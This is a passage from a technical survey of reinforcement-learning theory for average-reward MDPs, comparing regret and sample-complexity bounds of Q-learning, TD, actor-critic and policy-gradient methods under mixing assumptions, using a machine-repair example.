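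The value estimates also require every policy that POLITEX produces to explore enough. A follow-up paper, *Exploration-Enhanced Politex* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Lazić and colleagues, 2019), calls this assumption "often unrealistic" and instead assumes that the learner knows a single exploration policy in advance. The learner regularly runs this policy for about $\log T$ steps before returning to the policy it wants to evaluate. The paper describes these interruptions as "soft resets" because, after enough steps of exploration, the state depends little on what came before. The regret rises to order $T^{4/5}$.

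A soft reset can lead to a bad state. If $r=0.0008$ and the exploration policy runs the machine fast half the time, the machine is broken about 98 percent of the time, so most soft resets leave the operator with a broken machine. Soft resets still require uniform mixing, and at $r=0$ nothing resets a broken machine.

In *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021), Lazić, Yin and colleagues reduce the regret bound for POLITEX to order $\sqrt T$, with high probability. The policy depends only on the sum of past estimates, so they bound the error of the estimates' running average instead of the error in each phase. They also use the fact that the policies change slowly to tighten the bound on how far rewards deviate from gains.

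Their mixing assumption requires one step under any policy to bring any two distributions over state-action pairs closer by a fixed factor. The policy doesn't affect this factor, because two runs in the same state choose their next action from the same distribution. The factor is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. The assumption therefore holds only if any two actions, in any two states, have a possible next state in common. In the repair example the factor is $1-r$. The regret bound contains the inverse square of one minus the factor, which is $1/r^2$, or about 1.6 million for $r=0.0008$.

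### Optimistic Q-learning without a mixing assumption

*Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, 2019) presents one algorithm that needs no mixing assumption and another that needs one but has a better rate. The first, optimistic Q-learning, works in any weakly communicating MDP. It learns the values of a discounted problem with $\gamma=1-1/H$, where the horizon $H$ grows with the planned length of the run.

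The table of action values starts at $H$, the highest discounted total possible when rewards are at most 1. The learner always takes the action with the highest entry. When it takes an action in a state for the $n$-th time and reaches $s'$, it updates

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_n)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha_n\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\hat V(s')+b_n\big],$$

with step size $\alpha_n=(H+1)/(H+n)$. Here $\hat V(s')$ is its current estimate of the best value from $s'$, and $b_n$ is a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{H/n}$. High initial values and bonuses make rarely tried actions attractive, and the values of the states that lead to them rise accordingly. Each update uses a single transition, so the learner never has to wait for the state distribution to settle.

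Discounting introduces an error. In a weakly communicating MDP, the optimal discounted value, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, differs from the optimal gain by at most $\mathrm{sp}/H$ in every state, where $\mathrm{sp}$ is the span of the optimal bias. This adds up to $\mathrm{sp}\,T/H$ over the run. Learning the discounted values costs about $\mathrm{sp}\sqrt{HSAT}$, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. A longer horizon reduces the first cost and increases the second. They balance when $H$ is about $(T/SA)^{1/3}$, which gives a regret of order

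$$\mathrm{sp}\,(SA)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

The learner has to know the span or an upper bound on it. For the original repair example with $r=0.0008$, the span is 1,000.

Wei and colleagues describe weak communication as necessary for low regret. That is true only of a guarantee meant to cover every reward function.

### Mirror descent with uniform mixing

The second algorithm, MDP-OOMD, achieves expected regret of order $\sqrt T$ when every policy's chain is irreducible and aperiodic. The original repair example does not meet this condition, so suppose $r=0.1$ and careful running breaks the machine with probability 0.001 per step.

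Three constants then matter. Wei and colleagues define the mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ as the maximum over all policies. They sum the absolute differences between probabilities without halving them, so their threshold of 1/4 is a total variation distance of 1/8. In the modified example this gives 20 steps, compared with 13 for the usual threshold. The hitting time $t_{\text{hit}}$ is the largest value of $1/\mu^\pi(s)$ over all policies and states. The third constant, $\rho$, is a distribution-mismatch coefficient that compares how often the optimal policy and other policies visit each state, and it is never larger than $t_{\text{hit}}$.

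The algorithm runs a separate bandit algorithm in each state. A bandit algorithm is like an expert algorithm, except that it observes only the reward of the option it chose.

1. The learner follows one policy for an episode of about $t_{\text{mix}}t_{\text{hit}}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.
2. For each state, it collects segments of $N+1$ steps that start there, where $N=4t_{\text{mix}}\log_2T$. It leaves a gap of about $N$ steps between segments so that they are almost independent.
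3. It credits each segment's total reward to the segment's first action and divides by the probability of choosing that action, which corrects for how rarely the policy takes it. Averaging over segments gives an estimate for every action.
4. The bandit algorithms use these estimates to adjust the action probabilities for the next episode.

The analysis uses mixing in three ways. First, mixing makes the expected total reward of a segment that starts with action $a$ equal to $Q^\pi(s,a)+NJ^\pi$, up to an error of order $1/T$, because the starting state hardly affects the expected reward by the end of the segment. The term $NJ^\pi$ is the same for all actions, so it does not affect which one looks best. Second, mixing limits how much the gain and action values change between episodes. If the action probabilities change by a fraction of order $\eta N$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the gain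 changes by at most order $\eta N^2$ and the action values by at most order $\eta N^3$. Third, a long enough episode visits every state without deliberate exploration, which is why Wei and colleagues call an ergodic MDP "explorative by itself".

This kind of exploration relies on policies reaching bad states fairly often. In the modified example, a careful operator's machine spends one step in 101 broken, so $t_{\text{hit}}$ is 101. If careful running broke the machine only once in a million steps, $t_{\text{hit}}$ would be about 100,000, and the episodes would be about a thousand times longer because the learner would have to wait for a breakdown.

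The regret of MDP-OOMD, apart from logarithms, is of order

$$\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}^3\,\rho AT}+\big(t_{\text{mix}}^3t_{\text{hit}}A\big)^{3/4}T^{1/4}+t_{\text{mix}}^2t_{\text{hit}}A.$$

With $\rho=2$ in the modified example, the first term is smaller than the bound for optimistic Q-learning after about 8 million steps. The whole expression becomes smaller only after more than a billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms in both bounds. The learner also has to know $t_{\text{mix}}$ and $t_{\text{hit}}$ in advance.

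Wei and colleagues list several model-based algorithms that achieve a rate of $\sqrt T$ without assuming fast mixing, including UCRL2, by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, whose regret is of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$ for a diameter $D$. The stronger assumption made up for the lack of a model. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model-free learner could match the best possible regret.

### Reaching the faster rate with weaker assumptions

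*A Model-free Learning Algorithm for Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs* (Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) obtains $\sqrt T$ regret for weakly communicating MDPs, but its learner needs estimates of the optimal gain that become more accurate over time. *Sharper Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang and Xie, 2023) removes this requirement. Its method estimates differences between the values of states and maintains a confidence region for the optimal bias, and its regret is of order $S^5A^2\,\mathrm{sp}\sqrt T$.

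This bound grows with the fifth power of $S$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller than the bound for optimistic Q-learning only when $T$ exceeds $S^{28}A^{10}$, which is about $10^{31}$ steps for ten states and two actions. Agrawal and Agrawal (2025), in *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning*, also object that Zhang and Xie's algorithm counts transitions between selected pairs of states. It stores few enough counts to qualify as model-free, but they consider it closer in spirit to a model-based method.

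Agrawal and Agrawal's assumption is stronger than weak communication but weaker than uniform mixing. It requires a state $s_0$ that the agent reaches within $H$ expected steps from any starting state and under any policy, including policies that change over time. The learner has to know $H$ but not $s_0$. In a queue, $s_0$ can be the empty queue, which the system may reach quickly under every policy. A bound on the time to reach every state would be useless there, because some policies may almost never produce a very long queue.

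The alternating machine, which breaks on every fast step and works again one step later, shows why this condition does not require mixing. Two runs of "always fast" that start in different states are never in the same state at the same time, but each visits the working state within two steps. Agrawal and Agrawal therefore average over different numbers of steps. Let $L$ be the Bellman operator, which computes the best immediate reward plus expected next value for each state. They replace it with

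$$\bar Lv=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}L^hv.$$

The average gives two runs a common part even if they reach $s_0$ at different times. $\bar L$ provably shrinks the span of the difference between two value functions by a fixed factor, which $L$ may not do. The resulting algorithm has regret of order $H^5S\sqrt{AT}$.

The original repair example satisfies the condition with the working state as $s_0$ and $H=1/r$. The factor $H^5$ is then 100,000 for $r=0.1$ and about $3\times10^{15}$ for $r=0.0008$. Like the reference-state condition in other Q-learning papers, this condition excludes every irreversible change that a policy can avoid, so it fails at $r=0$.

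The table lists the regret bounds without logarithms or lower-order terms. For the first three rows it gives only the dependence on $T$ and omits approximation error.

| Source | Main assumption | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, original POLITEX | uniform mixing, every policy explores | $T^{3/4}$ |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, with added exploration | uniform mixing, one known exploration policy | $T^{4/5}$ |
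| Lazić and colleagues | uniform mixing, accurate average of value estimates | $\sqrt T$ |
| Wei and colleagues, optimistic Q-learning | weakly communicating, known bound on span | $\mathrm{sp}(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Wei and colleagues, MDP-OOMD | every policy irreducible and aperiodic | $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}^3\rho AT}$ |
| Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues | weakly communicating, estimates of optimal gain | $\sqrt T$ |
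| Zhang and Xie | weakly communicating | $S^5A^2\,\mathrm{sp}\sqrt T$ |
| Agrawal and Agrawal | one state within $H$ expected steps under any policy | $H^5S\sqrt{AT}$ |

### A near-optimal policy from one trajectory

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues proved a different kind of guarantee for weakly communicating MDPs. Their learner collects data from one trajectory, then returns a policy whose gain is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum from every state. The guarantee does not cover the reward lost while the learner collects data.

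The data come from a fixed positive policy. In a weakly communicating MDP, every positive policy has the same single recurrent class and the same transient states. The value-based version of the method uses this fact in three stages.

A run may start in a transient state, such as one in which the operator has not yet installed the machine, so the learner first waits long enough for the run to enter the recurrent class with high probability. It then records which states it sees, for long enough to visit the whole class.

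In the second stage, the learner estimates action values on the recurrent class with anchored value iteration. Ordinary value iteration applies the Bellman operator repeatedly and may fail to settle when the chain is periodic. The anchored version mixes each result with the starting table $Q^0$:

$$Q^k=\frac{2}{k+2}\,Q^0+\frac{k}{k+2}\,LQ^{k-1},$$

where $L$ now acts on action values. With exact updates, the error in the Bellman equation falls in proportion to $1/k$, without any mixing assumption. To approximate the updates, the learner uses the transitions it observes each time it takes a given action in a given state. These transitions are independent draws from the same distribution, no matter how slowly the chain mixes. Slow mixing can only make the learner wait longer between visits. The learner also saves data by estimating only the change from one update to the next.

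The third stage turns the result into a policy for the whole state space. In recurrent states, the learner favors the best action according to its table but gives every other action a small probability. In all other states, it chooses actions at random. The policy is then positive, so it has a single recurrent class, and Lee and colleagues can bound its loss of gain from every starting state.

The number of steps is of order

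$$t_{\text{exit}}+\frac{t_{\text{cov}}\,\mathrm{sp}}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\mathrm{sp}^2}{d_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $t_{\text{exit}}$ is the expected time to leave the transient states, $t_{\text{cov}}$ the expected time to visit all recurrent state-action pairs, and $d_{\min}$ the smallest long-run frequency of any such pair. The span is that of the optimal action values. The learner has to know all four quantities. For communicating MDPs, a second version needs none of them, because there are no transient states to leave and the learner can stop once its own estimate of the Bellman error is small enough. By comparison, Lee and Ryu's earlier fitted Q-iteration needed order $1/\varepsilon^8$ steps from one trajectory and an ergodic data-collecting policy.

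If $r=0.0008$, $\varepsilon=0.01$, and the data-collecting policy chooses between careful and fast running with equal probability, the last term is about $1.3\times10^{12}$ steps. The machine is broken for about 98 percent of those steps, and at the end of them the learner returns a nearly optimal policy.

With $r=0$ the example is no longer weakly communicating, and the waiting stage does lasting damage. The same data-collecting policy breaks the machine after 20 steps on average. The method would wait 275 steps for 95 percent confidence, and by then the machine would almost certainly be broken. It would then list the broken state as the only recurrent one and return a policy that chooses at random between running a working machine carefully and running it fast. In a weakly communicating MDP, waiting does no such damage, because every policy eventually leaves the transient states.

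The policy-based version of the method starts with the same waiting and listing, then alternates between estimating the current policy's action values and improving the policy. It keeps every action's probability above a floor $\alpha$. Lee and colleagues report a complexity of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ with increasing step sizes. Constant step sizes add a term of order $1/\varepsilon^9$.

The $1/\varepsilon^4$ rate treats several quantities as constants even though they depend on $\alpha$, which the theorem sets in proportion to $\varepsilon$. One of them is the largest ratio between the long-run frequencies with which two policies visit the same state. In the repair example with $r=0.1$, the machine is broken about half the time when it is nearly always run fast, but only about a fraction $\alpha$ of the time under the most careful policy allowed, so the ratio is of order $1/\varepsilon$.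 The number of iterations grows in proportion to this ratio, and the work per iteration grows with its fourth power, so the complete bound grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^9$ even with increasing steps.

### Regularizing toward a policy that mixes

*Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) starts from one known policy that mixes and keeps the learned policies close to it. This reference policy must meet the minorization condition for some number of steps $m$ and weight $\beta$, whatever action comes first, and the shared distribution must give every state a positive probability. The reference policy can therefore get from any state to any other in $m$ steps, which makes the MDP communicating. This excludes traps, but also the harmless weld and the uninstalled machine. Roger and colleagues leave transient states in single-trajectory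 learning to future work.

The condition is still much weaker than uniform mixing. In the two-room example, let the reference policy choose "stay" or "move" with equal probability. After any first action followed by one action from the reference policy, the agent is equally likely to be in either room, so the condition holds with $m=2$ and $\beta=1$. The policy "always stay" does not mix, but the condition does not require it to.

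The learner chooses action probabilities that maximize the expected action value minus a penalty for deviating from the reference policy. The penalty is a temperature $\lambda$ multiplied by a measure of the deviation. If this measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, each action keeps at least a fraction

$$\kappa=e^{-R/\lambda}$$

of its reference probability, where $R$ is the largest difference between action values in the same state. The first action is given and the other $m-1$ come from the learned policy, so at least a fraction $\kappa^{m-1}$ of the common part remains. Roger and colleagues show that $m$ updates consequently shrink the error by a factor of at most $1-\beta\kappa^{m-1}$. The same argument gives every state-action pair a minimum probability of appearing in the data.

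A higher temperature strengthens both guarantees but moves the solution further from the original optimum. Roger and colleagues' single-trajectory bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ is for getting within $\varepsilon$ of the regularized solution at a fixed temperature. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the original optimal gain, they lower the temperature in proportion to $\varepsilon$. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, $\kappa$ then shrinks exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, and the bound grows accordingly. Some other penalties, such as one based on the Hellinger distance, make this growth polynomial.

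Experiments with two grid rooms and a narrow corridor compared a reference policy that favored the doorway with uniformly random actions. When each attempt to enter the corridor had a 5 percent chance of success, the reference policy shortened data collection by up to a factor of five. When every attempt succeeded, it made data collection take up to three times as long.

The method works less well when mistakes lose a lot of reward, as the repair example shows. With a reference policy that chooses careful and fast running equally often, a temperature of 0.1, and $r=0.1$, the regularized solution still runs a working machine fast on about 0.5 percent of steps. With $r=0.0008$, a breakdown loses so much reward that this probability falls below $10^{-390}$. Roger and colleagues' single-trajectory algorithm waits for a fixed number of samples of every action in every state before each update,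 so near this solution it would practically never finish collecting data. The learner can follow the reference policy instead, but then it keeps breaking the machine for as long as it learns.

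## Geometric mixing in temporal-difference and actor-critic analyses

When an environment has too many states to keep a table entry for every state and action, a learner can describe each state $s$ by a short list of numbers, its feature vector $\phi(s)$, and estimate the state's value as a weighted sum of these features. Temporal-difference learning and actor-critic methods do this and update their weights after every step of a single run. Proofs of their convergence rates usually assume geometric mixing, which in these papers amounts to uniform ergodicity.

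### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the values of a fixed policy. In its simplest version, TD(0), the learner predicts the discounted value of state $s$ as $\phi(s)^\top w$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. After each step, it compares this prediction with the reward it received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The difference is the TD error,

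$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})^\top w_t-\phi(s_t)^\top w_t,$$

and the learner changes the weights in proportion to it, with a step size $\alpha_t$:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha_t\,\delta_t\,\phi(s_t).$$

A table is the special case in which each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Each update then changes only the entry for the current state.

Let $w^*$ be the weights at which the average TD update is zero when states occur with their stationary probabilities. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) proves that, from any other weights, a small enough step along the average update leads closer to $w^*$. If every state were drawn independently from the stationary distribution, the rest of the convergence proof would closely follow the one for stochastic gradient descent.

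In a single run, however, consecutive states are correlated. In the repair example with $r=0.1$, the machine works half the time under "always fast", but a broken machine has a 90 percent chance of still being broken at the next step. During a breakdown, the learner keeps adjusting its weights to the broken state and then most likely sees that state again. The current weights therefore carry information about the current state, and the average update given those weights differs from the stationary average. This systematic error is a bias in the statistical sense, which is unrelated to the bias of a state.

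### Waiting one mixing time

To control this error, Bhandari and colleagues assume that the chain is uniformly ergodic under the one policy being evaluated: from any start, its distance to stationarity after $t$ steps is at most $m\rho^t$. They define the mixing time $\tau(\varepsilon)$ as the first $t$ for which $m\rho^t\le\varepsilon$. For "always fast" with $r=0.1$, the distance is exactly $0.5\times0.8^t$.

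They also modify the algorithm. After each update, the learner scales the weights back if their length exceeds a limit $R$, which must be at least the length of $w^*$. If the features have length at most 1 and rewards are at most $r_{\max}$, no update can then move the weights by more than $\alpha G$, where $G=r_{\max}+2R$. For a constant step size $\alpha$, the argument has three steps:

1. Replace the current weights with those from $\tau$ steps ago. The weights have moved by at most $\tau\alpha G$ since then, and this changes the error by at most $6G^2\tau\alpha$.
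2. Treat the old weights and the current sample as independent. The current sample can depend on the old weights only through the state $\tau$ steps ago, and mixing has almost erased that state's influence. This adds at most $4G^2m\rho^\tau$. For independent weights and samples, the average error is zero.
3. Choose $\tau=\tau(\alpha)$, so that $m\rho^\tau\le\alpha$. The total error is then at most $G^2(4+6\tau)\alpha$.

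Ordinary noise adds up to $\alpha^2G^2$ to the squared distance from $w^*$ at each step. The correlation adds $2\alpha$ times the error above, so the sum is $\alpha^2G^2(9+12\tau)$. With $\alpha=1/\sqrt T$, the average weights $\bar w_T$ after $T$ steps satisfy

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat V_{\bar w_T}-\hat V_{w^*}\|_\mu^2\;\le\;\frac{\|w^*-w_0\|^2+G^2\big(9+12\,\tau(1/\sqrt T)\big)}{2\sqrt T\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

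The left side is the mean squared difference between the two sets of predictions, weighted by the stationary distribution $\mu$. The mixing time multiplies the noise term $G^2$ on the right. A second version of the bound, with decreasing step sizes, falls almost as fast as $1/T$, but the mixing time still multiplies it.

The learner uses every sample immediately, and the gap of $\tau$ steps exists only in the proof. The learner still needs more data, because, as Bhandari and colleagues put it, each stretch of $\tau$ observations provides roughly as much information as one independent sample.

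The effect of mixing alone shows up when the machine above is compared with a second one that has $r=0.0008$ and whose operator runs it fast on 0.8 percent of steps. The second machine breaks with probability 0.0008 per step, so it also works half the time, but its working periods and breakdowns last 1,250 steps on average. For a run of a million steps, the mixing time is 28 for the first machine and about 3,900 for the second. With the same $G$, the second machine's noise term is about 135 times larger. Making up for this takes roughly 18,000 times as many steps when the bound falls as $1/\sqrt T$, and roughly 135 times as many when it falls as $1/T$.

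### A proof without the limit on the weights

Bhandari and colleagues present the limit on the weights mainly as an aid to the analysis. Mitra (2024), in *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, removes the limit and shows by a short induction that the expected squared distance from $w^*$ never exceeds a fixed number $B$, which depends on the starting weights, the rewards and $w^*$. During the first $\tau$ steps, a small step size keeps the weights from moving far. After that, if the bound has held so far, the weights have moved little over the last $\tau$ steps, and the correlation adds only a term of order $\alpha^2\tau B$ to the squared distance. The average update reduces it by more, so the bound also holds at the next step.

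The induction works only if

$$\alpha\le\frac{\omega(1-\gamma)}{C\,\tau(\alpha)},$$

where $C$ is a constant of at least 8 and $\omega$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average feature products, $\sum_s\mu(s)\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and one feature per state, this limits the step size to about $10^{-5}$ for the faster of the two machines and to less than $10^{-7}$ for the slower one. The learner therefore has to know the mixing time in advance. Mitra notes that other finite-time analyses without a limit on the weights have the same requirement, whereas Bhandari and colleagues avoid it. But their learner needs a suitable limit $R$, and their formula for a safe one requires $\omega$, which also depends on the unknown stationary distribution.

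Ignoring logarithms, the main error term in Mitra's final bound is of order $\tau B/(\omega^2(1-\gamma)^2T)$. The mixing time still multiplies this term, so the simpler proof does not reduce the amount of data needed for slowly mixing chains.

### Actor-critic methods

An actor-critic method also improves the policy. The actor is a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. The critic is a TD learner that estimates the values of the current policy. In the average-reward version, the learner keeps a running estimate $\eta_t$ of the gain and subtracts it from the reward instead of discounting:

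$$\delta_t=r_t-\eta_t+\phi(s_{t+1})^\top w_t-\phi(s_t)^\top w_t.$$

At each step it updates the gain estimate, the critic and the actor:

$$\eta_{t+1}=\eta_t+\beta'_t(r_t-\eta_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+\beta_t\,\delta_t\,\phi(s_t),$$
$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha_t\,\delta_t\,g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ with respect to $\theta$ at the current parameters. If $\delta_t$ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic predicted, and the last update makes it more likely. With an accurate critic and states drawn from the stationary distribution of $\pi_\theta$, the actor's average update is the gradient of the gain.

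*A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies this algorithm with step sizes that shrink as $t^{-3/5}$ for the actor and $t^{-2/5}$ for the critic, so the actor changes more and more slowly relative to the critic. A slower actor gives the critic time to adapt to each policy change but delays improvement. With these exponents, the smallest squared gradient norm of the gain during the run falls as $t^{-2/5}$, apart from logarithms and the error due to imperfect features. About $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ samples are therefore enough to bring it below $\varepsilon$, whereas earlier methods that estimated the critic anew for each policy needed about $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

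Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, keep the actor and critic step sizes in a fixed ratio, which is closer to common practice. They bound the errors of the gain estimate, the critic and the actor in terms of one another. If the actor's step size is a small enough fraction of the critic's, all three errors shrink together, and the number of samples needed drops to about $\varepsilon^{-2}$. They also assume that the gradient of the stationary distribution with respect to the policy parameters changes smoothly.

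A small gradient does not imply a nearly optimal policy. Suppose the policy in the repair example has a single parameter, the log-odds of running fast, and $r=0.1$. If the operator runs fast 94 percent of the time, the squared gradient is below 0.0001, but the gain is only 0.51, compared with 0.8 for "always careful". The gradient is small because a softmax policy that almost always picks the same action changes very little with its parameter.

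### The same constants for every policy

A convergence proof for TD learning needs geometric mixing for one chain. A proof for an actor-critic method needs it for every policy the learner may reach, because the policy changes at every step. Wu and colleagues compare the real run with a hypothetical one in which the policy stays fixed for the last $\tau$ steps. The two runs stay close because the actor moves slowly, and the hypothetical run approaches the stationary distribution of the fixed policy. Since the fixed policy may be any policy the learner has used, the same constants $m$ and $\rho$ must work for all of them.

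Wu and colleagues state the geometric mixing assumption for a fixed $\theta$, while Chen and Zhao state it for any $\theta$. Read literally, both allow $m$ and $\rho$ to depend on the policy, but both papers then use a single mixing time with a single pair of constants.

The two readings differ when $r=0$. A softmax operator runs fast with some probability $q>0$, so each softmax policy mixes geometrically and the literal version holds. But the mixing time grows without bound as $q$ approaches 0, so no single pair of constants works for all of them. Every softmax policy also has gain 0, so the gradient is zero everywhere and the operator's initial policy already meets the near-stationarity goal.

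The stated rates also omit the environment's mixing speed. Both papers have a mixing time proportional to $\log T/\log(1/\rho)$ and treat $m$ and $\rho$ as constants in their sample counts. A lower repair probability can therefore greatly increase the required data without changing the exponent of $\varepsilon$.

### The exploration assumption

Both actor-critic analyses make a separate assumption about the matrix

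$$A_\theta=\mathbb E\big[\phi(s)\,(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top\big],$$

where $s$ follows the stationary distribution of $\pi_\theta$ and $s'$ is the next state. This matrix determines how the average critic update depends on the weights. The assumption is that $A_\theta$ is negative definite for every $\theta$, with all eigenvalues at most $-\lambda$ for one constant $\lambda>0$, so that every error in the weights shrinks on average.

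Chen and Zhao call this assumption "Exploration". They explain that without enough exploration, $A_\theta$ may lack full rank, the equation for the critic's target may have no solution, and the critic may not converge. They cite work on discounted reward to add that in the tabular case the condition holds if the policy explores all state-action pairs. With average reward, the features must also be unable to represent a constant, because adding the same number to every value leaves all TD errors unchanged and the critic could not correct the shift.

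The repair example shows how demanding the condition is. With one feature, equal to 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is broken, $A_\theta$ is a single number, the negative of the long-run frequency of breakdowns. The assumption therefore requires every policy to break the machine on at least a fraction $\lambda$ of all steps. "Always careful" violates it for every $r$, even though it mixes in 14 steps when $r=0.1$. Softmax policies that come arbitrarily close to "always careful" violate it too, because their breakdown frequency approaches zero.

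With $r=0.0008$, breakdowns occur on at most about 0.08 percent of steps even under "always fast", because the machine is already broken most of the time. This limits $\lambda$ to about 0.0008. Both papers keep the critic's weights within a radius of $2/\lambda$ when rewards are at most 1, so the radius here is at least 2,500. Uniform ergodicity alone would allow a policy to eventually stop visiting some states, but the exploration assumption requires the policy to keep moving between states enough to determine all the weights.

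### What the critic learns in an environment with a trap

When $r=0$, the outcome depends on which recurrent class the run ends in. Suppose a TD learner with $\gamma=0.99$ and one feature per state evaluates "always careful". If the machine starts out working, the estimate for the working state converges to 80, and the estimate for the broken state keeps its initial value because TD updates only the states that the run visits. If the machine starts out broken, the estimate for the broken state converges to 0 and the estimate for the working state keeps its initial value.

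The learner can also lose access to a state before its estimate is accurate. If the operator chooses between careful and fast running with equal probability, the working state has a value of about 15.1, and the machine breaks after 20 steps on average. With a step size of 0.1 and initial estimates of 0, the estimate for the working state is about 1.6 after 20 steps. Data collected after the machine breaks never improve this estimate.

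Shared features make this worse. If the only feature equals 1 in both states, each update in the broken state also lowers the prediction for the working state by 0.1 percent. The prediction halves after about 700 steps and approaches 0. The theorem of Bhandari and colleagues applies because the chain has a single aperiodic recurrent class and the feature condition holds. Its error measure weights states by their long-run frequency, so it gives zero weight to the working state's error of 15.1.

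The actor in an average-reward method stops improving as well. After the breakdown, the rewards, the gain estimate and the TD errors all go to zero. If the policy has separate parameters for each state, its choices for a working machine stay as they were at the breakdown.

Panda and Bhatnagar (2023) make the same assumption for methods intended to be safe in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic...*. Actions incur costs for unsafe behavior, and the long-run average of these costs must stay below a threshold. The learner adds the costs to the objective with a weight that rises while the estimated average exceeds the threshold. They obtain the same sample count of about $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$, and both versions they test meet the cost limit in three simulated robot tasks.

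But they assume that the process is ergodic under every policy. One of their motivating examples is a self-driving car that should reach its destination without accidents. The assumption fails if an accident can permanently end the car's operation and careful driving could avoid it.

### Regret of sampled policy gradients

The actor-critic bounds above concern the size of a gradient, while regret counts the reward lost during learning. Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2023), in *Regret Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithm for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give what they describe as the first regret bound for average-reward policy gradients with general parameterized policies. The bound is of order $T^{3/4}$ and requires every policy's chain to be irreducible and aperiodic.

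Their learner has no critic. It estimates action values from well-separated segments of the run, as the MDP-OOMD algorithm of Wei and colleagues does, so the wait between samples is real here and not only part of the proof. Each policy stays fixed for an epoch of

$$H=16\,t_{\text{hit}}\,t_{\text{mix}}\sqrt T\,(\log T)^2$$

steps. The factor $\sqrt T$ is new compared with MDP-OOMD and makes the estimates more accurate in longer runs. As with MDP-OOMD, the learner has to know both $t_{\text{mix}}$ and $t_{\text{hit}}$, although some later estimators do not need a known mixing time.

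Even in the small example used earlier for MDP-OOMD, where $r=0.1$ and careful running occasionally breaks the machine, a single epoch would take more than $10^{14}$ steps.

Bai and colleagues give two reasons for assuming more than weak communication. Under weak communication alone, the state distribution may not converge geometrically, so the mixing time no longer bounds the values. It is also unclear how to construct a gradient estimate whose bias vanishes as the run gets longer. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) reports that a policy-gradient method by Ganesh, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025) improves the regret to order $\sqrt T$ but still assumes ergodicity.

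### Averages instead of mixing

Ganesh and Aggarwal obtain regret of order $\sqrt T$ under the weaker assumption that every policy in the learner's class has a single recurrent class. This assumption allows transient states and periodic chains. Their actor-critic method averages each update over about $\sqrt T$ consecutive steps, because the time-averaged state distribution converges even when the distribution at a single step does not.

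Two constants replace the mixing time. $C_{\text{hit}}$ is the expected time to enter the recurrent class from the worst starting state. $C_{\text{tar}}$ is the expected time to reach a state drawn at random from the stationary distribution, starting anywhere in the recurrent class. Each is the maximum over the policy class, and $C$ is their sum. After $t$ steps, the average of the state distributions is within $C/t$ of the stationary distribution. For the machine that alternates between working and broken, $C$ is 1/2, although the mixing time is infinite.

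Transient states cause a separate problem for the critic. Under "always careful" with $r>0$, the broken state has long-run frequency zero, so a weight that affects only its value has no effect on the average update. Other policies have different transient states, so no fixed set of features can keep the critic's matrix at full rank for all of them. Ganesh and Aggarwal require the matrix to reduce errors only in directions that affect the average update. They then show that the run enters the recurrent class early in each round with high probability and do the rest of the analysis there, so the critic never has to learn the values of transient states.

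Apart from logarithms and errors due to imperfect features or policy parameters, the regret is of order

$$\big(C^2C_{\text{tar}}+C_{\text{tar}}\big)\sqrt T.$$

The actor needs a further condition that limits how deterministic the policy can become. Ganesh and Aggarwal assume that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities, has eigenvalues above a fixed positive number for every policy. Suppose the operator's policy has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing fast, which is the same in both states. The matrix is then a single number, $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the probability of choosing fast. A lower limit of 0.0099 keeps $f$ between 1 and 99 percent.

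For $r=0.1$ this restriction hardly matters, because the best allowed policy has gain 0.79. For $r=0.0008$ the best allowed gain is 0.36, compared with 0.8 for "always careful". The regret bound compares the learner only with allowed policies, so it does not include this difference. As $r$ falls from 0.1 to 0.0008, the factor $C^2C_{\text{tar}}$ rises from about 1,000 to about 170 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound drops below the trivial value of $T$ after about a million steps for $r=0.1$ and about $3\times10^{16}$ steps for $r=0.0008$.

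With $r=0$, the restriction excludes "always careful", so every remaining policy has a single recurrent class and the unichain condition holds. These policies all have gain 0, so breaking the machine causes no regret, as under Guan and colleagues' definition.

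## Distribution-mismatch coefficients in policy-gradient theory

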